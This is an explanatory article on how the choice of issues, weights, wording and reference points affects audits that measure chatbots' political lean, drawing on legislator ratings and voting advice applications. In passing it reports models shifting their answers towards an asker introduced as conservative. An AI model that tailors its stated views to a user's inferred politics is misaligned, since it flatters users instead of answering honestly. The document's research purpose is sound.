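# How the choice of issues shapes the political lean measured in chatbots

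## How an audit turns answers into a political position

In a political audit, testers ask a chatbot political questions and infer a political position from its answers. Academics, newspapers, think tanks and the companies that build chatbots all run such audits, and they usually place the leading chatbots left of centre. Each result reduces anywhere from sixteen to about fifteen hundred answers to a phrase or a number, and those answers may not all lean the same way.

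*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, agreed with two statements about welfare that are scored in opposite directions. Agreeing that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support counts as a right-wing answer, while agreeing that government should do more to see that everyone is provided for counts as a left-wing one. An audit that included only the first statement would place the model on the right on welfare, one with only the second would place it on the left, and one with both would place it near the middle. This raises the question of how far a verdict such as "left of centre" depends on which issues an audit covers, how much each counts, which country they come from, and who or what wrote the questions.

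### From issues to a score

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) describes the shared design of these studies as a fixed set of political questions, a score for the answers, and a scale for placing the result. In more detail, an audit has six steps. The choice of issues affects all six, most visibly the first.

An auditor first chooses the issues, which are matters of public dispute such as the minimum wage or abortion. An audit's coverage is its list of issues and the share of questions on each. Most auditors borrow an existing questionnaire, so their coverage depends on what its writers chose to ask. They most often borrow the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements that has been online since 2001. Its subjects include globalisation, abortion and astrology, and Faulborn and colleagues object to the inclusion of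 astrology.

The auditor then chooses the items, which are the individual questions or statements put to the model. One issue may have several items, so two audits can list the same issues but differ in how much they cover each one. Suppose one audit has eight statements on taxation and one on abortion, and the other has the reverse. A model that answers to the left on taxation and to the right on abortion will come out left in the first audit and right in the second.

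Someone then has to set the key, which determines which answer to each item counts as left and which as right. Two members of Faulborn and colleagues' team did this by hand for 89 statements, marking whether agreeing with each one was a left-wing or a right-wing response and whether its subject was economic or cultural. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between coders that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when they never differ, was 0.77 for the first judgement and 0.76 for the second. That is good by the standards of such work, but the two still read some of the statements differently. Another method uses survey data and counts as left whichever answer Democrats give more often than Republicans. The difference between how the two groups answer an item is its partisan gap. Under either method, some issues drop out because left and right do not divide over them. Törnberg and Schimmel,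 for example, coded six of the 62 Political Compass statements as not political.

In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Washington think tank Brookings tested seven chatbots using a fairly typical procedure for collecting answers. The researchers opened a new chat window for each question, asked for the chatbot's preference, and told it to pick one of the listed options. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They asked every question three times and entered the most frequent answer in the quiz. Faulborn and colleagues mostly let their models write freely and trained a classifier, a second program, to sort each text into agreement, disagreement, neutrality or irrelevance. In CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), a Princeton group describes a method with no listed options and no answer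 key fixed beforehand. Two language models rated each of ChatGPT's answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

The coverage of issues can change even at this stage, because an audit can only score the answers it gets. Google's Gemini refused to answer any of the Brookings researchers' questions. When they asked the chatbots to rate the two American parties from 0 to 100, nearly all either declined or gave both parties 50. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers they collected because the classifier's confidence was too low. Such gaps do little harm to the comparison if they are spread evenly across the issues. But if a model answers questions about taxes and refuses those about abortion, its score reflects only its answers on taxes, even though the questionnaire covered both.

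The fifth step is to weight the answers and combine them into a lean score, the number that the audit reports as the model's political position. An item's weight is how far its answer can move that number. Törnberg and Schimmel, for instance, gave strong answers on the Political Compass two points and mild ones one point, positive for right and negative for left, and took the average. Weighting all items equally still gives an issue with five items five times the influence of an issue with one. Ready-made quizzes may also weight items unequally without showing users the weights. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs the scoring of the Political Compass Test from outside and finds that the answer to an economic statement can move its coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement.

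Last, the auditor compares the lean score with a reference point, which may be a scale's midpoint, a party, a parliament or a public. The word "centre" has no defined meaning before this step.

### Where the questions come from

The questions of an audit, taken together, are its item set, and most item sets belong to one of six families.

Website quizzes are designed to show people where they stand politically. Besides the Political Compass Test, auditors often use the Political Typology Quiz from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The version that Brookings used has 16 questions and sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

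Opinion surveys offer questions carefully designed by professional pollsters and, more usefully, thousands of people's answers to compare with the model's. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) presents an early example, OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built from nearly 1,500 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel. The questions range from science and politics to personal relationships. Faulborn and colleagues took some of their statements from the World Values Survey, which pollsters conduct in many countries.

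A voting advice application is an election tool that matches a user's responses to policy statements with the answers of parties or candidates. It covers the issues of one campaign in one country, and the parties' answers are already available for comparison.

Some researchers write their own lists, which gives them control over the coverage and responsibility for it. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, The Washington Post put such a list to six models in 2026.

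OpenAI and Anthropic have each developed their own evaluations. OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts, arguing that political quizzes seldom resemble what people ask a chatbot. Brookings objects that outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed these tests or whether the two measure the same thing.

Finally, some prompts come from real users, who typed them into a chatbot for their own purposes. These prompts cover whatever users care to ask about, so they may include many topics that no pollster would think of and omit many that every pollster covers. Although the Princeton audit ran through the personal ChatGPT accounts of 167 people in five American states, it does not belong to this group because the researchers supplied the questions.

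### Left, right and centre

On economic matters, "left" usually means more redistribution and a larger role for the state, and "right" means freer markets and lower taxes. On social matters, which some authors call cultural, the left puts more weight on individual freedom in private life, and the right puts more on authority and traditional norms. The Political Compass Test gives a separate coordinate for each. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the test's economic axis covers attitudes towards markets, redistribution and the role of the state, and its social axis covers authority, individual freedom and social norms.

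Measuring economic and social views separately is useful because a person's position on one is a poor guide to their position on the other. Many voters, for example, want both generous pensions and strict policing. Faulborn and colleagues split their measure in two because research suggests that two dimensions describe American voters' ideology better than one. An audit that reports a single number has to add the dimensions together, so the result depends on how many items come from each. The sum also hides important differences, since a model can score zero by being firmly left on economics and firmly right on social questions, by giving mild answers everywhere, or by setting out both sides and never choosing.

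The midpoint of a political scale depends on the statements used. On the scale of Faulborn and colleagues, which runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, a model scores zero when it agrees with left-wing and right-wing statements to the same net degree. If the right-wing statements are extreme and the left-wing ones mild, a moderate conservative will reject most of the former, accept some of the latter, and score left of zero. With a different choice of statements, the same person would score on the right. An auditor who relies on the midpoint therefore assumes that the people who wrote the statements balanced them well.

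An audit can instead compare a model's answers with people's, as OpinionQA does with the American public and 60 groups within it, defined by traits such as age, religion and income. For their survey items, Törnberg and Schimmel measured whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Such a reference point is easier to interpret than a midpoint, but it ties the result to a place and a date. An answer in favour of public health insurance may be to the left of American public opinion but in the middle of public opinion in a European country. The paper that introduced OpinionQA warns developers against optimising a model to match it, since an exact match with public opinion could itself be a problematic goal.

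### Wording, answer format and the identity of the asker

Lean scores also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the issues, and an audit can easily mistake one cause for another.

A wording effect is a change in a model's answers when the proposition stays the same but the words around it change. Faulborn and colleagues tested for this with three versions of every statement, including one that reversed its meaning, and ten different lead-ins. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, came out moderately left when the lead-in asked for its opinion and far to the right when it said "please respond". The statements were identical, so the issues cannot explain the change. GPT-3.5's opposite answers to the two welfare statements are harder to interpret. Faulborn and colleagues attribute them to framing, and the wording of the first statement is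 certainly loaded. But one statement is about what a claimant owes society and the other is about what the state owes its citizens, and many people would accept both. Two items are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the issue.

Answer format is the form in which the model has to reply. When Faulborn and colleagues demanded a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a written response, scores shifted far more than when the lead-in changed, and in no consistent direction. Convovo, a research and design studio, used a stricter format during the 2026 American midterm campaign. It asked two models about nearly 500 races through their developer interfaces and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.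 The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ordinary users see.

Answers also depend on the political identity the asker states. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of items on which six models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A user's politics seem to matter much less when ChatGPT has them only from past conversations. In the Princeton audit, they moved answers towards the user's side by 0.08 standard deviations, too little to distinguish reliably from chance.

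Two audits that disagree usually differ in several of these respects at once, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how the choice of issues affects the result. Rescoring one set of answers with some items left out gives better evidence, because only the coverage of issues changes while the wording, format and asker stay the same.

### Lean scores in public use

Under American procurement rules, a chatbot's measured political lean can affect its sales to the federal government. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", seeks to limit federal purchases of language models to those that show "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In October 2026 the Pentagon told its acquisition officials how to apply the order, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The guidance gives contractors 15 business days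 to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules, and lets officials ask for information about a model's evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

The press cites lean scores in the same dispute. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* took the Washington Post's results as a sign that Trump's push against "woke" AI had so far changed little. Törnberg and Schimmel observe that others go further and treat a measured left lean as proof that developers have built their own preferences into their products.

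Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias, so a buyer, a vendor and a newspaper can each cite a different audit of the same model. They could also cite different results from Brookings' own testing, in which Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier round but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

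## Why the choice of issues can change the score

Two audits can place the same chatbot differently even if it answers consistently and both teams score its answers without error. A lean score is an average, so it depends on which issues are included. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be and what limits it. Much of the evidence comes from older political science research on ratings of American legislators and on voting advice applications.

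### The lean score as a weighted mean

Suppose an audit has n items. The key turns the answer to each item into a number x between −1, the most left-wing answer on offer, and +1, the most right-wing. Each item also has a weight, w. The lean score L is the weighted mean of the keyed answers:

L = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Grouping the items by issue shows where coverage comes in. Let p be an issue's share of the total weight, which is the same as its share of the items when all items count equally. Let m be the model's mean stance on that issue, that is, the average of its keyed answers to the items about it. For k issues, the same score is

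L = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₖmₖ

The auditor alone sets the shares, and also influences the model's stances by choosing which statements represent each issue. Unequal weights have the same effect as unequal shares, so a quiz that weights economic answers more heavily than social ones, as the Political Compass Test does on its separate axes, would tilt a combined score towards economics.

Now give the same model a second item set, in which the issues have shares q instead of p. If its mean stance on each issue stays the same, the difference between the two scores is

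L(first) − L(second) = (p₁ − q₁)m₁ + (p₂ − q₂)m₂ + … + (pₖ − qₖ)mₖ

The issues' shares of each set add up to 100%, so when one issue's share grows, the share of at least one other must shrink. A model with the same stance on every issue will therefore get the same score from any mixture of them. The mixture matters only if the model's stances differ between issues, and it matters more when they differ more. Scores from two sets can differ by at most the share of items that moved from one issue to another, multiplied by the distance between the model's leftmost and rightmost stances.

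If the two sets also use different statements about the same issue, the model's stance on that issue may change too. The difference in scores then has a second part, which is each issue's share in the second set times the change in the model's stance on it. For example, two audits that each used a different one of the two welfare statements GPT-3.5 accepted could produce different scores even if both gave welfare the same share.

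### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model leans left on the environment, welfare and social questions, and slightly right on taxes and on law and order. Audits A and B cover these five issues in different proportions.

| Issue | Mean stance | Share in A | Contribution to A | Share in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | −0.6 | 30% | −0.18 | 10% | −0.06 |
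| Welfare | −0.5 | 20% | −0.10 | 10% | −0.05 |
| Social questions | −0.4 | 30% | −0.12 | 10% | −0.04 |
| Taxes | +0.1 | 10% | +0.01 | 30% | +0.03 |
| Law and order | +0.3 | 10% | +0.03 | 40% | +0.12 |
| Lean score | | 100% | −0.36 | 100% | 0.00 |

Audit A would report a clear left lean and audit B none, although the model has the same views in both. Half of the items moved to a different issue between the audits, and the model's stances span 0.9, so the scores could differ by at most 0.45. They differ by 0.36. About two-thirds of that difference comes from cutting the share of the three left-leaning issues, and the rest from increasing the share of the other two. Giving all five issues equal shares produces a score of −0.22, but equal shares are also a choice. They give law and order the same weight as the environment, and the score would change if the auditor split social questions into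 abortion, immigration and gay rights.

The choice of issues can move the score only so far, because a weighted mean cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. This model's score must therefore lie between −0.6 and +0.3. If its stance on both taxes and law and order were −0.1, every mixture would produce a score between −0.6 and −0.1, and the auditor's choice of issues would change the size of the lean but not its direction. So anyone who attributes a left-of-centre verdict entirely to the mixture of issues has to identify at least one issue on which the model's mean stance is not left of centre.

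This limit depends on how issues are defined. "Law and order" may cover both prison sentences and police oversight, and a model could lean right on the first and left on the second. Dividing issues more finely widens the range of possible scores. If every item counts as its own issue, an auditor who picks items one by one could turn a left-leaning score into a right-leaning one, provided the model gave at least one right-wing answer.

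### Sampling error over items

The example treats the model's stances as known, but an auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of items. The usual measure of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the keyed answers divided by the square root of the number of items.

A model that answers some items firmly to the left and others firmly to the right might have a standard deviation of 0.8 across items, which is high for a scale from −1 to +1, where the maximum is 1. The standard error of its score would then be about 0.10 with 62 items, the number in the Political Compass Test, and about 0.18 with 20. A score of −0.36 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.56 to −0.16 with 62 items and −0.71 to −0.01 with 20, and the second interval barely excludes the centre. Two separate sets of 62 items drawn from the same source could easily produce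 scores 0.2 apart by chance.

Repeating the same questions, as Brookings did, gives a steadier answer to each one but does not reduce the error from the choice of questions, because it gives no information about the questions the quiz left out. This error affects comparisons between models less. If two models answer the same items and tend to agree with the same ones, some of the error is the same for both and cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

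The formula for the standard error assumes that the auditor drew the items at random from a defined population. An auditor interested only in the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test has the whole population, so there is no sampling error over items. An auditor who wants to generalise to politics as a whole would need to draw from a list of all political questions, and no agreed list exists. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, note that the number of possible statements is in theory infinite and that a designer could replace any statement with another.

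An auditor could reasonably draw issues from several sources, such as the bills before a parliament, the promises in party manifestos or the political questions that users type into chatbots, but each issue's share of the list would depend on the source. Any list also becomes outdated. Poole (1981) lists the five issues that interest groups used most often in rating American senators in 1977: food stamps, the minimum wage, the financing of social security, the price of natural gas and the B-1 bomber. An auditor today might keep the first three but would probably give the last two less prominence.

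If the items aren't sampled from a defined population, a standard error describes at best how much the score would vary across item sets written by the same people in the same way. If those people favour certain issues, adding more of their items will shrink the standard error but won't remove the effect of their preferences on the score.

### Where a statement divides people

An auditor can also change the result by choosing a more extreme statement about the same issue. Suppose an audit scores agreement with a right-wing statement as +1 and disagreement as −1, and averages the scores. Two invented examples of such statements are "Income tax should be slightly lower" and "The government should abolish income tax". A centrist might well accept the first and will almost certainly reject the second. A centrist who did both would score +1 on an audit with only the first statement, −1 on one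 with only the second, and 0 on one with both.

Each statement has a dividing line, or cutpoint, which is the position on the left–right scale where people switch from one answer to the other. The line is near the centre for the first statement and far to the right for the second. Rejecting the second statement therefore shows only that a person is not on the far right, but the key counts it as a left-wing answer.

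If people always answer according to their position, those to the right of an item's dividing line give the right-wing answer and those to the left give the left-wing answer, whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. If items have equal weight and answers score −1 for left-wing and +1 for right-wing, a person's lean score is the share of dividing lines to their left minus the share to their right. They score zero if half the lines are on each side, wherever the middle of public opinion lies.

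The spacing of the lines also matters, because it can make a mild lean look extreme even when the set of items is balanced around zero. Someone slightly left of centre might sit at −0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. If the dividing lines are spread evenly over the whole scale, 40% lie to the person's left and 60% to the right, and the lean score is −0.2. If all the lines lie between −0.1 and +0.1, they are all to the person's right, and the score is −1.

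### What political scientists found in ratings of legislators

This problem first became prominent in the study of the United States Congress. According to Charnock's *More than a score*, two interest groups in the mid-twentieth century, one of them the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), helped to replace detailed tables of votes with a single percentage showing how often a lawmaker had voted "right". The American Conservative Union (ACU) later published similar ratings from the other side. These ratings resemble a political audit in which selected roll-call votes are the test items and the group's own position is the answer key.

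James Snyder argued in his 1992 article "Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings" that the groups' choice of votes distorts their ratings. Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues summarise his reasoning in *The R2 = .93* (1999): the groups' samples are biased against lopsided votes, so the ratings exaggerate how extreme legislators are. A 90 to 10 vote separates a small fringe from everyone else, so the line dividing the two sides is far from the centre. In a close vote, the line is usually near the middle. A group that uses mostly close votes will therefore rate moderates on either side of the centre near 0 or 100.

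The ACU's Senate ratings for 2017 show the kind of gap this argument predicts. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) describes four roll calls during Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court. Three Democratic senators, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, sided with the Republicans on three of them. The ACU used only the fourth, a change to the Senate's rules that split the chamber exactly along party lines. For the full year, it gave Heitkamp and Donnelly 0% and Manchin 8%, the highest score of any Democrat. The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, received 48%, and no senator scored in between. On DW-NOMINATE, a widely used measure based on far more of the voting record, Manchin was only 0.053 from Collins on a scale from −1 to +1, but 0.707 from the most liberal Democrat.

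The two measures use different methods and different votes, so the choice of votes may not explain the whole contrast. But Kisaalita also drew hundreds of random samples of 25 and 100 votes and found that they placed legislators in line with the full record. The ACU usually selects about 25 votes, so the small number is less of a problem than how the group picks them.

Evidence from Brunell and colleagues suggests that selection cannot produce just any result, because two nearly separate sets of votes put legislators in much the same order. In 1995 the ADA and the ACU chose only one Senate vote in common out of the ADA's 20, and only four in the House. Even so, each group's ratings almost perfectly predicted the other's in reverse. In a regression for 1996, one rating accounted for 96% of the variation in the other in the Senate and 95% in the House.

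The liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the conservative American Conservative Union (ACU) did not place House members at the same positions on the liberal-conservative scale. Between 1971 and 1996, the ACU gave House members a score of 0, its most liberal rating, 1,031 times. The ADA gave a perfect 100 in only 18.5% of those cases, and 90 or more in only 44%. Brunell and colleagues conclude that each group distinguishes finely among its friends and lumps its opponents together at the bottom. The ADA's votes tend to divide liberals from one another, while the ACU's tend to divide conservatives. *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* (Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, 1999) found a related problem in comparisons between years. Because the groups use different votes each time, the scales can "shift and stretch", and a legislator's rating may change even if their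 views do not.

### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications are closer to chatbot audits because they use policy statements. Walgrave and colleagues directly tested how statement selection affects one of them, Doe De Stemtest, a Flemish application for the 2007 Belgian election. Political scientists from four universities had prepared a shortlist of 50 statements that covered a wide range of issues, with more statements on the important ones and a balance of left-wing and right-wing formulations. The parties had already answered the statements, and a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians was asked about all 50 by telephone.

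The real application had room for 36 statements. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 from 50, and Walgrave and colleagues simulated 500,000 of these selections at random. For each selection, they found the party that agreed most with each of the 1,000 respondents, treated that party as the application's advice, and counted how many respondents were matched with each party. The respondents and their answers were the same every time, so only the selection of statements could change the totals.

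The share of people advised to vote for the Christian democrats and their ally, the largest force in the election, ranged from 5% to 32%. For the liberals it ranged from 0.3% to 23%, and for the far-right Vlaams Belang from 4% to 26%. These are the extremes across half a million selections, and most results were much closer to the average. The Christian democrats' average was 16%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, so about 95% of selections would have given them between 8% and 24%. That is a threefold difference, even though every selection came from the same carefully balanced shortlist.

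The simulation probably understates how much the choice of statements matters. Any two selections of 36 statements from a list of 50 share at least 22, while lists written by two independent teams might share very few. Drawing different selections from the same shortlist also can't reveal a tilt in the shortlist itself. On average, 39% of the advice favored the socialists and their ally, who won only 16% of the vote in 2007. Vote share is a poor test of whether the advice was right, because voters do not choose on policy alone, but a different shortlist might have produced a very different average.

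Walgrave and colleagues then repeated the exercise with weighted statements, so that an issue counted more for parties that had written more about it in their manifestos. The average standard deviation across the five main parties rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points, mostly because the liberals' figure more than doubled. When some statements carry more weight, including or omitting them changes the results more.

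*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest designer could achieve with Smartvote, the main Swiss voting advice application, which about a fifth of eligible voters used in 2023. The researchers searched for the subsets of Smartvote's 75 questions that most favoured each party in the canton of St. Gallen. The most effective subset raised a party's share of the top recommendations by 261%. Changing the method of matching voters to candidates raised a party's share by at most 105%. Choosing questions in this way requires knowledge of how people will answer, and the researchers rated it as unlikely but high in impact.

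They also describe a subtler method, in which a designer removes no questions but adds some whose answers closely follow those to an existing one. Asking the negation of a question, for example, in effect doubles its weight. This can also happen by accident in a chatbot audit, if a researcher includes three versions of one statement to test the effect of wording and then counts them as separate items.

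Issue selection does not make such applications meaningless. In *A perfect match?*, Lefevere and Walgrave (2014) examined the same Belgian application and found that its output resembled that of a simple model that matches voters to the nearest party on a left–right scale.

The same mechanism applies to chatbots. A researcher can hold a chatbot's recorded answers fixed, as with the Belgians' answers, and rescore them with other selections of issues, for instance without fringe questions. Snyder's argument about close votes is also relevant, because designers of voting advice applications look for statements that distinguish between parties, and chatbot auditors have similar reasons to prefer controversial issues. If most of the chosen statements divide people near the centre, a chatbot slightly to the left of the public could give the left-wing answer to nearly all of them.

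The size of these effects does not carry over to chatbots. A voting advice application recommends the party that best matches a voter's answers, so a tiny change in agreement can change the recommendation. A lean score is an average, so it changes more smoothly. The ranges found in Belgium and Switzerland also describe how many voters are matched to each party, which has no equivalent for a single chatbot. The ADA's and the ACU's rankings agree closely because most disputes in Congress follow one liberal–conservative line, so their agreement does not guarantee that two questionnaires will rank chatbots in the same order.

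The arithmetic of dividing lines assumes that respondents answer from a position they hold. That is a reasonable approximation for a senator with a long record, although party pressure and tactics also affect votes. But a chatbot's answers can change with the question's lead-in or answer format, so a dividing line estimated from people may be in the wrong place for a chatbot.

### Estimating the dividing lines

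Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, is meant to correct for the difference between mild and extreme statements. In an exam, it uses the same set of answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each student is. In politics, a dividing line replaces difficulty and a left–right position replaces ability.

The common two-parameter version gives each item a dividing line, b, and a discrimination, a, which describes how sharply the item separates people on either side of that line. For a person at position θ, the probability of a right-wing answer is

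P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A person positioned exactly at a statement's dividing line has a 50% chance of accepting it. Suppose both income-tax statements have a discrimination of 2, with the mild one's line at −0.1 and the extreme one's at +0.8. A centrist at 0 then has a 55% chance of accepting the mild statement and a 17% chance of accepting the extreme one. Because a centrist already has an 83% chance of rejecting the proposal to abolish income tax, doing so does little to move that person's estimated position to the left.

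A computer program estimates the dividing lines from the answers of many respondents by finding the positions and lines that fit those answers best. If only people who give right-wing answers elsewhere accept a statement, the program places its line far to the right. If acceptance has little to do with people's other answers, the program gives the statement a low discrimination, and the statement has little influence on anyone's position. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron, 2000) developed a separate correction for the ADA's ratings with the same aim. In simulations, the corrected ratings followed legislators' preferences more closely than the original ones.

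*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) applies item response theory to chatbots, using 105 items on American economic and social issues. Its method first estimates how likely a model is to avoid answering, then estimates the model's political position from the remaining answers. This prevents refusals from being counted as moderate views. The researchers found that standard models often avoided political prompts. To calibrate the scale, they trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and included the two original models for comparison.

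Each of the six models answered every item 105 times, producing 630 answers per item from only six respondents. Repeated answers from one model show how much its answers vary, but they cannot replace the differing positions of the hundreds of legislators or thousands of voters normally used to locate a dividing line. The researchers had also given four of the six models their politics, so the lines partly reflect what the researchers considered liberal and conservative.

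If an item set contains nothing on law and order, neither item response theory nor any other statistical model can recover a chatbot's views on it, even with plenty of respondents. The mix of issues also still affects the score when a chatbot leans left on some issues and right on others. A model with a single left–right dimension has to combine those views into one position, and the issues with the most items and the highest discrimination influence that position most. The zero point is also still a convention. Researchers often set it at the average of the respondents used for calibration, so "left of centre" then means left of their average.

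## Chatbots' positions issue by issue

The choice of issues can remove or reverse a chatbot's left lean only if the chatbot is neutral or right-leaning on at least one issue. Studies that examine chatbots issue by issue have found such issues, but they are a minority for most leading chatbots, and researchers have not found the same ones in every group of models.

### Thirty American topics

The largest test of this kind relied on members of the public instead of an answer key. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed Americans the answers in head-to-head comparisons, without naming the models, and asked about their political slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view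 LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 18 judgements each, or 180,126 in total, an average of at least 250 on each model's answer to each question.

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty.

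The widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. If an auditor drew ten of these topics at random, the model would lean left on most of them in more than 99% of the possible draws. Its average would also lean left in nearly all of those draws, unless its leans on the other six topics were much stronger. But an auditor who already knew the results could pick only those six and report no left lean.

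Harrison reports that the average slants of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. An average like Google's or DeepSeek's could result from neutral answers on every topic, or from left-leaning answers on some topics offsetting right-leaning answers on others. The choice of topics would hardly matter in the first case, but in the second it could determine whether a model appears to lean left or right.

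Models can also lean in different directions on the same issue. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall presents three chatbots' answers to the question of whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Respondents saw the answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-slanted, the one from Google's Gemini as neutral and the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. Dropping the death penalty from an audit would probably shift Qwen's measured lean to the right and Nova's to the left. The same choice of topics may therefore affect different companies' results in opposite ways.

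Hall also reports a later run on models released by late summer 2025. Respondents again saw all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whereas in the earlier results OpenAI's models had ranked first and xAI's second.

### What a perceived lean measures

These scores describe how Americans read a chatbot's answers. Hall defends the method by arguing that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so users' judgement is the most relevant standard. The method also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which answer counts as left, as an answer key does.

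The drawback is that readers may object to an answer for several reasons. Qwen's answer on the death penalty argued for abolition and did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Respondents may have reacted to the position, to the omissions or to both. Republicans also perceived a stronger left slant than Democrats did, so the size of a score depends on who is in the sample. Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. This matters less for the 30 topics than for others, because most involve conflicts between values that facts alone cannot settle.

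The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of a topic from the effect of its wording, because each topic has only one question. A score for "school vouchers" is a score for one question about school vouchers. A second question can change the result considerably, as when GPT-3.5 gave opposite answers to two statements about welfare.

### Newer models on the same questions

In June 2026, The Washington Post put the same researchers' questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It limited answers to 30 words and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Answers from OpenAI's model endorsed replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. They also argued against the death penalty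 and for overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending. The lean therefore extended across economics, criminal justice and election rules.

The totals show how much the choice among these 30 questions could matter. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 answers (80%), only right-leaning arguments in one, and both in the other five. Scoring these as −1, +1 and 0 gives an average of −0.77. Since only six answers were not purely left-leaning, any selection of eight or more questions would still produce a left-leaning score. An auditor could avoid that result only by choosing seven or fewer questions with prior knowledge of the answers.

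According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, for an average of −0.43 on the same scale. No selection of these questions could give it a right-leaning score, although selecting only the 17 on which it gave both sides would produce a score of zero. Schaul found that Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, so its score would be close to zero for almost any large selection.

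This robustness applies to the Post's format as well as its questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 replication, found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 34.0% of answers once the word limit and the newspaper's other instructions were removed. The three-way coding is also coarse, because an answer can mention both sides and still clearly favour one.

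### Eight policy areas in European questionnaires

The clearest evidence of exceptions comes from older models and European questions. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used 239 statements from voting advice applications for elections held between 2021 and 2023 in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. Three annotators sorted the statements into eight policy areas taken from the Swiss application Smartvote, and 193 fitted at least one. The researchers gave English translations of the statements to six models: GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5.

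The researchers first tested which answers were stable enough to count. For each statement they prepared three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning, and they used several instructions. They collected 30 answers to each prompt. A statement passed if the model clearly favoured one answer across the 30 attempts, kept it when the paraphrase or the order of the options changed, and switched when the meaning was reversed. The models had the most trouble with the reversals, where even the larger ones changed their answers much less consistently than six students who took a shorter version of the test.

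For the statements that passed, Ceron and colleagues calculated a stance on each policy area:

Stance = (agree answers / statements annotated "agree") − (disagree answers / statements annotated "disagree")

The annotations show whether accepting a statement supports or opposes a policy. The score runs from −1 for opposition to +1 for support, and dividing by the number of statements of each kind corrects for areas where most statements are of one kind. A score near zero can mean that a model's answers cancelled out or that too few of them were reliable, so the researchers marked areas where a model averaged fewer than six reliable statements.

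The larger models supported a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and more environmental protection, all usually associated with the left. But they also supported law and order (policies that favour discipline and public safety) and gave moderate support to free-market economics and restraint in public finances. They took no clear stance on restricting migration. A tendency to agree with everything is unlikely to explain this mixture, because a model that did so would have failed the tests with reversed statements.

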